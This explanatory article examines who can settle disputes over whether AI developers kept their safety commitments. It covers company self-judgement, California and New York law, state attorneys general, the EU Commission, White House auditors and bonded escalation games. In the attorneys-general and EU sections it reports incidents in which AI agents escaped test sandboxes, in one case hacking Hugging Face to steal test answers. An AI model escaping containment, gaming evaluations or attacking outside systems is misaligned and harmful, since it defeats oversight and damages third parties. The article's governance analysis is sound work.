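# Who should settle disputed claims about whether an AI system met a safety commitment

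## What exactly is disputed when a lab is said to have missed a safety commitment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for how they will handle severe risks, chiefly that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, or could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such rules in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish rules of this kind, and four more joined the agreement later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published them by December 2025.

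A safety framework is a developer's published statement of its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks, usually including who decides. Anthropic (2026) later described the principle behind the first version of its framework as if-then commitments, under which the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first sets capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff then test the model, trying to draw out everything it can do. If it reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the upper threshold, Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development.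 An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership keeps the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains, as Samadi (2026) points out in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*.

Other frameworks follow the same outline, but some leave parts out. All twelve frameworks covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven address the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it without any safeguards). Only nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's capabilities. These gaps matter in a dispute because a critic cannot accuse a company of ignoring a threshold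 it never set, and a reassuring test result is weak evidence if nobody tried hard to get the model to succeed.

### Commitments, thresholds and triggers

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise, voluntary or legally binding, to do or not do something for safety. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its current models every three to six months. If eight months pass without one, Anthropic has missed the commitment.

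An evaluation threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a model requires specified safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never promised that Astra would stay below this threshold, so reaching it broke no promise. OpenAI would breach its commitment if it carried on without the stronger safeguards after Astra reached the threshold.

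A conditional policy trigger is a stated fact that, once established, brings a law, pause, payment or other measure into effect. For example, a statute might suspend sales of any model that a government laboratory confirms has copied itself onto outside computers. The suspension would apply even to a company that had made no safety commitment.

One sentence can combine a commitment, an evaluation threshold and a trigger. Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay is the commitment, "highly capable" refers to the evaluation threshold, and the trigger depends partly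 on facts about other companies' unpublished work.

### Four kinds of dispute

The simplest disputes are about recorded facts, such as whether staff ran a test before release, or whether a report reached the outside reviewers within a week of reaching the board, as Anthropic's policy provides. Anyone who holds the emails, logs and contracts can usually settle these disputes easily, but critics normally do not have them. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

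People can agree on all the facts and still dispute what a commitment requires. Anthropic's policy requires an external review whenever a Risk Report both covers highly capable models and has been significantly redacted by the company. Read literally, this means the company owes no review if it crosses the capability threshold and publishes the full report. Yet an earlier table in the same policy, which lists what Anthropic plans to do at that threshold, includes Risk Reports "subject to external review" and doesn't mention redaction. According to a footnote, the table is an overview and not a source of additional plans, which favours the narrower reading. A critic who had read only the table could still accuse the company in good faith of missing its commitment.

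It can also be unclear whether a sentence is a promise at all. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally, and it describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". OpenAI's text has also been hard for outsiders to interpret. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High capability in cybersecurity "probably" calls for safeguards against a misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend) during large-scale internal use. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex later centred on what that provision meant.

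On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated AI research. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains how these apparently contradictory statements can both be true. The report's statement was about a single model, while the filing's was about where the company expects its research to go, which counts because the policy covers a speed-up that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

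People who agree on what a commitment's words mean can still disagree about measurement. One route to the same threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, where AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A doubled pace fits two such years into one, so the gain must be about 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the test, someone has to estimate both the present pace and an unobservable one, the pace to expect without significant help from AI.

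Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then examined the question with access to the private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. No available method can measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

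In a longer-running case about biology, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It also said the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

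The remaining disputes are about judgement, such as whether a safeguard was adequate. OpenAI's standard is that risk is "sufficiently minimized", Google DeepMind's is that it is at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". Two experts can accept the same test results but disagree about whether they meet any of these standards, because they disagree about how much risk is tolerable for a given benefit. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

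A company can make a breach easier to establish by writing a number into its framework, because the question then depends more on measurement and less on judgement. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, while Microsoft chooses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Even when a framework sets a number, someone must first judge that this score on this test corresponds to real danger. As Samadi observes, thresholds often mix technical evidence with institutional judgement from the start.

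### One accusation with all four inside it

Suppose a developer called Calder publishes this promise: "Before release, we will complete outside red-teaming and apply adequate safeguards for models with significant biological capability and broad availability." Red-teaming means hiring people to attack the safeguards. Calder then releases a model to 300 business customers, and a critic accuses it of breaking the promise.

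Calder can answer in four ways. It can reply that the red team finished the day before release, although the team's report has a later date (recorded fact). It can argue that the promise covers only models with both features, and that 300 customers are not broad availability (wording). The critic instead reads the "and" as joining two groups of models, so that the duty applies to a model in either group. Calder can also deny that the biological capability was significant, because in its trial 12 of 100 novices completed a practice task without the model and 19 of 100 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (measurement). Finally, it can argue that its filter was adequate because it stopped 96 percent of harmful requests in testing (judgement).

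The critic must win on wording and on measurement, and then on at least one of the other two questions. Suppose a neutral observer gives the critic a 70 percent chance on each of the first two and 50 percent on each of the others, and treats all four as independent. The chance of winning at least one of the last two is 75 percent, so the accusation has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 37 percent, chance of succeeding. The critic would probably lose despite having at least even odds on every question. A verdict of "no breach" could also hide that Calder tested late and filtered badly, and escaped only because of the word "and". It is usually better to ask the four questions separately.

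### What any way of settling the matter needs

Before anyone can decide whether a lab met a commitment, they need resolution criteria, a written rule for what counts as yes, what counts as no, and which evidence decides. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a fairly good example. The company aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that would match or exceed everything participants in its public bug bounty could find. It would judge success by a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". The goal had a date, a comparison and a named piece of evidence, but "more substantial" left room for argument, and Anthropic itself marked the goal as completed on October 6, 2026.

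The criteria should also specify which version of a framework applies, because otherwise the two sides may be arguing about different promises. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the old one.

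Whoever decides needs access to the evidence, and the public may need some of it as well. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which may well be right, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning. In an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company that had lost a dispute would have had reason to use the veto.

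The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be and which side loses if it falls short. For example, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July 15, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, as Zinner notes. That evidence would be enough under a rule that requires only a plausible crossing, but not under one that requires a crossing to be more likely than not. Anthropic says it has applied the safeguards anyway in unclear cases, which in effect puts the burden on the side claiming that a model is safe.

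A deadline is necessary because a correct answer can come too late to affect a release. The decision must also become final at some stage, so that nobody can reopen the question merely because they are dissatisfied. There must also be a consequence, such as a delayed release, an added safeguard, a payment or a public correction, and its size depends partly on where the promise appears. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, alongside the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Depending on which document promised a test, missing it could therefore be a legal matter or only embarrass the company.

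### Three mechanisms and how to compare them

In an escalation game, people back their answers with bonds, which are sums of money they lose if the final decision goes against them. Each new answer must carry a larger bond than the last. The process stops when nobody raises the bond or when someone calls in a final judge.

In a staked dispute round, holders of a system's token (a tradable digital asset) have a fixed period to overturn a provisional answer by staking enough on another. If the dispute continues, it can end in a vote of token holders, weighted by how much each voter has staked.

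An independent adjudicator is a named person, panel or body that is not a party to the dispute and has the authority to decide it. An auditor also examines a developer's evidence and reports on it, but may have no power to decide the dispute.

Methods of settling these disputes can be compared on six criteria. The first is accuracy, which has to be assessed separately for facts, wording, measurements and judgements, since a method that works well for checking timestamps may work very badly for deciding whether a safeguard was adequate. Resistance to money and pressure matters because a large developer may gain far more from a favourable answer than its critics can afford to spend opposing it. Access to private evidence determines whether the disputed test can be examined at all. Speed has to be judged against the interval between model releases, and cost includes the money that participants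 must lock up as well as any fees. The last criterion is acceptance by the losing side, because a developer that rejects the result can keep selling its model and a critic who rejects it will keep making the same accusation.

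## Who decides these disputes today?

No single court, regulator or auditor has the authority to decide whether an AI company kept its safety commitments. The company decides first, and usually nobody reviews its answer. Public authorities can overrule it on some legal questions, though mostly after something has gone wrong. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

| Who decides | Before release? | Must they give reasons? | Can anyone appeal? |
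|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Only where its framework or the law calls for a published report | Not to anyone outside the company |
| California's attorney general and courts (SB 53) | They can fine a company for a breach, but the act gives no power to block a release | A court must; the attorney general need not explain a refusal to sue | Yes, against a court's ruling |
| New York's authorities (RAISE Act) | Not in force until January 1, 2027; then much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
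| Other state attorneys general | They can demand that testing stop, but need a court to compel it | A court must | Yes, once a court has ruled |
| The European Commission | Yes on paper, though lawyers dispute its reach over models still in testing | Yes | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | No announced power to do so | No announced duty | No announced route |

### Inside the company

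OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026, after Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). No outsider had to agree that Astra had reached the threshold, or that the new controls were strong enough for work to resume. OpenAI said its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a company will sometimes decide against its own short-term interest. But OpenAI made this decision within weeks of its models hacking another company, when it had strong reason to look careful.

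Anthropic involves slightly more people in the decision. If it goes ahead with a model partly because of a marginal risk assessment (an estimate of how much Anthropic adds to the danger other developers already create), the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The trust is a separate body that elects most of the board. In April 2026, Anthropic also allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. None of these changes lets the trust overturn a finding that a model is below a threshold.

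Anthropic made one such finding in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Had it decided otherwise, it would have had to set out the main dangers of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic admitted that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Outsiders learned that the decision was difficult only because the company told them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

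Leaving these decisions to the developer has practical advantages. The people who trained a model know best how to draw out what it can do, and they can delay a release the same day a test goes badly. They also work with material that the company cannot safely share, such as the details of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks. An outside judge would first need to learn much of this from the company it was judging.

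The trouble is that the accused is also the judge. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its own rules:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- It left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason in writing first or taking the best of several attempts.
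- In one area, it had not designed the tests to leave the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic concluded that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to believe about the three-day delay. The missing techniques are more serious, and only Anthropic could say how much difference they would have made. Anthropic also resolved the ambiguity itself, and it responded to the delay by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. One lesson it drew was that its policy needed more flexibility. A neutral judge might have agreed with every finding but not let the company choose its own remedy.

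### When the company rewrites the rule

A developer can also change the commitment. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability threshold to a required set of safeguards. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after the decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced that text with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy relies much more on disclosure, through the safety roadmap and the Risk Reports. As GovAI explains, the reports include the company's reasons for continuing and let it signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, as described above. But critics now often have to ask whether a report was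 complete and its reasoning sound, rather than whether the required safeguards were in place. That is harder to decide because it depends less on recorded facts and more on judgement.

Smaller amendments can matter as much as the rewrite. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that the threshold for AI research could mean a doubling of either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first, which is probably harder to reach because researchers could work twice as fast and still have to wait for computing power. It described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A year earlier, it had amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection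 against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has good reason to revise its policy, because some of its early rules were bad. For example, the safety margin in the 2024 list required predictions that nobody knew how to make with confidence. Not every change has favoured the company, as the trust's new powers show. Anthropic publishes each version with its date, usually with a marked-up copy showing the changes, so outsiders can check a release against the policy that applied that day. But they can't tell from the record whether Anthropic changed a rule because it was wrong or because it was about to become inconvenient. An outside judge could reduce this problem by deciding at the start of a dispute which version applies, but no outside judge has that job today.

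Employees are in the best position to notice a breach. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its internal reporting policy that gave staff more channels for reporting violations and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The company still handles those reports itself. An employee or critic who wants someone else to decide has to turn to the law.

### California and New York

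California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some voluntary promises binding. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. It has stricter rules for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

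The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could avoid a penalty for an overconfident safety claim if its staff had sensible grounds for believing it at the time.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Critics can complain to that office, as they did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but the act gives them no right to sue the company or to receive an explanation if the attorney general does nothing. If a case goes to court, the company may have replaced the model several times by the time a judge rules and any appeal ends.

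Employee reports give the attorney general one way to obtain private evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, and Kodama and Chen list violations of a developer's published safety policy among the things employees may report. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Every three months, these developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a problem before a model is released, but receiving them does not in itself give officials the power to stop anything.

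Because the company writes the rule that the state then enforces, it has an incentive to make vague promises. A developer that promises a precise test by a precise date is easier to penalise than one that promises to act responsibly. SB 53 limits this problem by listing topics that every framework must address, including risk assessment, the use of third parties and the security of model weights, but it doesn't specify how demanding the promises must be. A company that weakens its framework also weakens its legal duty from then on.

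In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These rules would involve the state before release, when most threshold disputes begin. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, but that the safeguards might still be necessary.

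New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can use it to settle disputes yet. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and their frameworks will have to be more detailed, which should make breaches easier to identify.

Both states could lose their role. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and prevent states from making their own rules. The proposal would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. If Congress adopted it, complaints that now go to California's government would presumably go to a federal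 agency instead.

### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

Officials in other states have acted without waiting for AI laws of their own. On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI about a hacking incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. It then spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI learned that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

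The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including earlier warnings and internal complaints about safeguards, and to protect any staff who came forward. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. One of the two models was unreleased, so they were trying to intervene before release. But developers use hacking tests to find out whether a model has reached a cybersecurity threshold, and a company that stopped them altogether would have less evidence for deciding that.

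The letter gives reasons at some length, but it is a demand, not a ruling, so there is nothing to appeal until a court acts. OpenAI could refuse to stop testing, and the attorneys general would then have to persuade a court. The request to keep documents has more force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence it should have kept.

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework. They also did not invoke SB 53, which only California can enforce, and California's attorney general did not sign the letter. A court could therefore find against OpenAI on every point in the letter without deciding whether OpenAI had kept a safety commitment.

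### The European Commission

The European Commission is now considering the same incident, along with one at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

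Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

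These are the strongest powers of any authority in the table, but the Commission has few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff just before the powers took effect. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, said the Commission's AI Office needed more resources, expertise and political backing.

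OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents for the inquiry voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were "currently assessing the replies", as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Almost five months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission had not formally opened a case.

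It may not have the power to decide this dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

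The Commission says a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the inquiry also suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company would be in breach for failing to foresee the risk, whatever the status of the model that did the hacking. The Commission has already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the act required after an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. This implies that the act covers at least some incidents in testing.

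The facts of the Hugging Face case may help the Commission. According to the attorneys general, the agent ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the research exemption would be a weaker defence for OpenAI's use of it. OpenAI could reply that testing a released model with its safeguards off is still research, but the exemption's wording refers to activities before a model reaches the market.

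Unlike a company's leadership, the Commission must give reasons for a formal decision, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. Judges will therefore probably have the final say on the research exemption, possibly years from now. By then, even a successful recall might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators look at whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice, and consider requiring them to cut a model's internet access until they have dealt with the safety problem. His suggestion comes closer than any other idea in the European debate to having an outsider judge a safety commitment while the judgment can still affect the model.

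### The White House and its auditors

In the United States, the federal government has so far avoided ruling on particular commitments. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government has a framework for vetting the most capable models before release, but that the White House planned to keep it from the public. The companies that have seen the framework may know what standard they have to meet, but critics cannot tell whether a released model met it.

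The White House has been more open about the Accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that supporters present it as "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

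The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that same date to review compliance with the Accord.

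An auditor with enough access and independence to judge well could improve on a company checking itself. But the White House described the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, which need not include ruling on whether the company broke a promise. The company's own board reviews compliance. The announcement mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings and no way for a critic to bring a complaint. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the announcement also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline and release its next model before its auditor had reported on anything.

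## How does an escalation game settle a question?

A critic who thinks a company broke a safety commitment can complain to an attorney general but cannot make anyone rule on the complaint. An escalation game would let the critic force an answer by putting money at stake, with the side that turns out to be wrong paying the other.

Reality.eth, which Edgar (2017) introduced as Reality Check, is a working example. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together), and uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. These programs can count bonds and time the replies, but people have to work out whether an answer is true. The bonds give them a reason to do so.

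### From question to final answer

Under the rules in Reality.eth's *White paper*, the asker writes the question, sets a time limit for replies, names an arbitrator and can offer a reward. The countdown starts when somebody posts an answer with a bond. Before time runs out, anyone can post a different answer, or the same one again, with a bond at least twice as large as the last. Each new answer restarts the countdown. If nobody replies in time, the latest answer stands, whether or not it is right.

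Before that happens, anyone can pay the arbitrator for a ruling, which freezes the question until the arbitrator rules. The arbitrator can be Kleros, a service that draws jurors to decide online disputes. Its jurors vote after an evidence period that typically lasts three to seven days.

Suppose the first bond is $100 and the clock runs for one day, which Kleros gives as the typical setting. If every reply comes at the last moment, the dispute grows like this:

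| Doublings | Bond needed | Days until the answer is final, without arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 1 |
| 5 | $3,200 | 6 |
| 10 | $102,400 | 11 |
| 20 | $104,857,600 | 21 |

If two sides take turns, the side in the lead after ten doublings has $136,500 locked up and the other has $68,200. The rules don't limit the number of replies, but each extra day requires a bond twice the size of the previous day's.

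*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) explains, for a related design, why the bonds start small. If everyone posted a single small deposit, an attacker could cheaply push every question into the expensive last stage, but honest users couldn't afford to take part if that deposit were large. Raising the deposit in rounds keeps ordinary questions cheap and makes a long fight costly.

### Who receives the losers' bonds?

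In the white paper's example, a question carries a reward of 100. Alice gives the right answer with a bond of 1, and Bob replaces it with a wrong answer and a bond of 2. Alice reposts her answer with a bond of 4, and Bob reposts his with 8. Charlie then posts Alice's answer with 16, Dave posts Bob's with 32, and Charlie ends the dispute by posting Alice's again with 64.

Alice and Charlie get their own bonds back. Each losing bond goes to the next person who gave the right answer, so Alice collects Bob's 2, and Charlie collects Bob's 8 and Dave's 32. Charlie also receives the reward but owes Alice 4 for taking over her answer. Overall, Alice profits by 6 and Charlie by 136, while Bob loses 10 and Dave loses 32.

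The payment to Alice exists because someone who knows the answer may not be able to afford to defend it. In a dispute about a lab, an employee might post a small bond on what actually happened and leave the expensive rounds to someone richer.

Two charges reduce these winnings. Newer versions of Reality.eth destroy 2.5 percent of each claimed bond except the final one. Whoever calls the arbitrator pays the arbitration fee and can recover it only from the losers' bonds.

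### Why the honest side should win

An outsider who sees a false answer backed by a $1,000 bond must post $2,000 to correct it. The outsider gains $1,000 if the correction survives and loses $2,000 if it fails. Ignoring fees and any reward, the correction is profitable on average if the outsider's chance of success, *p*, satisfies *p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 2,000, or *p* > 2/3. Anyone with solid proof has a chance well above that, so a false answer should attract strangers who care only about the money, and a liar who expects them has little reason to post one.

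The prospect of arbitration also deters false answers. Suppose a company would gain $10 million from a false answer, and the arbitrator wrongly accepts false answers 5 percent of the time. Lying is worth 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000 on average, before counting the bond. The company loses its bond in the other 95 percent of cases, so a bond of more than about $526,000 makes lying unprofitable. The arbitrator may therefore never have to hear the case, which is why Reality.eth can rely on a slow and expensive arbitrator and still settle most questions quickly.

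*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) includes a formal result of this kind, due to Schwartzbach. A buyer pays for goods and can dispute delivery by staking an amount equal to the price. The seller can match that stake and go to an arbiter. If the price is *x* and the arbiter errs with probability γ, a buyer who falsely denies delivery gains *x* with probability γ and otherwise loses *x*, for an average loss of *x*(1 − 2γ). At a price of $1,000, lying costs the buyer an average of $800 if the arbiter errs 10 percent of the time, and an average of nothing if it errs 50 percent of the time.

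These arguments assume that honest people have enough money, notice the false answer and can know the true one, and that the arbitrator usually rules correctly.

### What if the honest side runs out of money?

The developer Isaac Patka took about $20,000 from a shared fund by giving a false answer on Reality.eth. Several groups had put $50,000 into the fund to show that the system was safe. Patka's account, *Exploiting Inattention & Misconfiguration of Composable Goverance Tooling*, says the attack began with a question about whether the fund had agreed to pay Patka $19,420.69. Patka answered yes, and the defenders corrected the answer within a day. Patka then answered yes again with twice their bond, which was more than the opposing wallet held. The question had no working arbitrator who could overrule the highest bidder, so the false answer became final. The fund's signers could still have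 vetoed the payment during the next 24 hours, but they didn't.

A rich party can raise the bond by much more than the rules require, because doubling is only the minimum. A company could open with a bond of $10 million, and a critic would then need $20 million to reply at all. The critic's practical option would be to pay for arbitration. Kleros points out that the arbitration fee is fixed, so a party may prefer paying it to doubling the bond again. An affordable arbitrator therefore helps a poor but honest critic more than the bonds do.

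Even well-funded parties can end up staking too much. The first challenger needs a two-thirds chance of success for the bet to be worthwhile, but as the bonds keep doubling, the earlier ones soon add up to roughly the size of the next. A player who raises risks that next bond to win all the earlier ones, including their own. Raising then looks worthwhile at anything better than even odds, and at lower odds still for a company that has other reasons to want a particular answer. Patka compares this to a dollar auction, in which the second-highest bidder also pays, so people bid more than a dollar for a dollar.

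*Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* describes an escalation game for prices in which, if stakes double each round, costs stay under control only when each round has a better than 50 percent chance of ending the dispute. With a 40 percent chance of another round, the expected total cost is five times the cost of the first round. If that chance is 50 percent or more, the expected total has no limit, and in practice the cost stops growing only when somebody runs out of money or the rules cap the stakes. People are most likely to keep disputing a question when the evidence is mixed, which is a serious problem for a mechanism meant to handle contested safety claims.

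### Who is paid to look?

Bonds pay people only for finding errors, so checkers earn nothing when every answer is true. Suppose an expert needs $5,000 worth of time to check whether a lab ran a promised test, and one answer in a hundred is false. The expert would spend an average of $500,000 for each false answer found, so a $100 bond gives them no reason to check.

The same problem affects Arbitrum, a system that processes transactions away from Ethereum and posts the results there. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that checkers usually go unpaid as long as every posted result is correct. Arbitrum itself cites research finding that, without payment for checking, there is no stable outcome in which everyone always checks. If everyone checked, nobody would lie, so checking would waste money.

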